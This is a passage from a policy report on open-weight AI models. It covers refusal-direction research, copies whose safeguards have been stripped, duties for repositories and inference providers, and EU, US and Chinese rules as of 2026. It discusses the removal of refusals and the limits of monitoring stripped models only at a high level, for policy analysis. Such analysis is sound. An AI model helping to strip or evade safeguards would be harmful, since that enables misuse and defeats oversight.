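Thinking Machines Lab argues for open weights on the grounds that the people who do a job know best what AI should do in it and should be able to shape their own models. Every model carries its developer's assumptions, and "open weights make those choices inspectable and revisable". The company also warns that without strong open models, the expertise to train and run AI could become concentrated in a few laboratories.

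The research on directions supports this argument. Arditi, Nadaf, Young and many others could inspect and edit models because the weights were public. Open weights also let a smaller institution change a model whose values it does not share, as the Thomson project did. The Singapore Consensus likewise notes that keeping some models closed might "significantly hinder open-science or concentrate large amounts of power".

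Openness also partly answers the argument from adoption. Once one person discovers how a safeguard fails, everyone can use the finding, just as everyone can use a stripped copy once one person has made it. Developers of closed models can also apply what outsiders learn from open ones. But finding a flaw does not repair copies that people have already downloaded, and deployers still have to install any fix.

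This is a stronger argument for having good open models than for publishing every model. Researchers can learn a lot about refusal from a model that would be of little use to a weapons maker. Thinking Machines Lab makes the same distinction, writing that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward".

### Duties for hosts and inference providers

The remaining position places some responsibility on the companies between the developer and the user. These include repositories such as Hugging Face, where people download models, and inference providers, which run open models on their own servers for paying customers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting platforms can adopt terms of service that allow them to "remove models modified for harmful purposes".

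Hosts and providers can still act after the developer has lost control of the weights. A repository can take down a model stripped of its safeguards and make it harder to find. An inference provider can check who its customers are, watch for signs of misuse and stop serving someone. Requiring these steps would do the most good for the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run them without a provider. Hardware requirements alone offer only partial protection, but here they would give providers a chance to intervene.

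The duties would do little about small models, which people can run and misuse on their own computers. A model removed from one repository can also reappear on another, perhaps in a country with different rules. Providers in that country could serve stripped models to customers elsewhere.

Hosts would also need to recognise a stripped model, since its weights are ordinary numbers and its publisher can give it any name. Özcan and colleagues describe a security scanner, connected to Hugging Face, that has helped identify vulnerabilities in thousands of models. This suggests that checks on that scale are possible, but the scanner looks for threats such as hidden backdoors. To find missing refusals, a host would have to send harmful requests to each model and judge the answers. It would then have to decide how to handle legitimate uses, such as security research or the Apertus safety tests.

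These positions are largely compatible. A developer could test a copy with its safeguards removed, use the result to choose a release tier, publish openly if the danger is low, and rely on hosts to limit some of the remaining misuse. The main disagreement is over models with both serious dangers and large benefits. For those, the argument from adoption favours caution, because a developer cannot take the weights back after publishing them. Waiting also has drawbacks, especially for defenders and researchers who have no other access to a comparable model.

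### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models whether or not their weights are public, but it has fewer requirements for some open ones. Article 53 requires providers to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, is exempt from the first two requirements but must still meet the other two.

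The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not specifically require them to test an abliterated copy, but adversarial testers who left the refusals in place would learn little about the risks of publishing the weights.

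Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues report that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

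In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It also required a classified process for testing advanced cyber capabilities and deciding when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Because the process is classified, the public may not learn how an open-weight model performed. The order's benchmarking covers cyber capabilities, so it would not by itself detect whether a model whose safeguards have been removed can help with biological weapons.

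In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. If the final rules keep those terms, they could affect whether a Chinese developer publishes a new model, but they would not restrict the spread of models already public.
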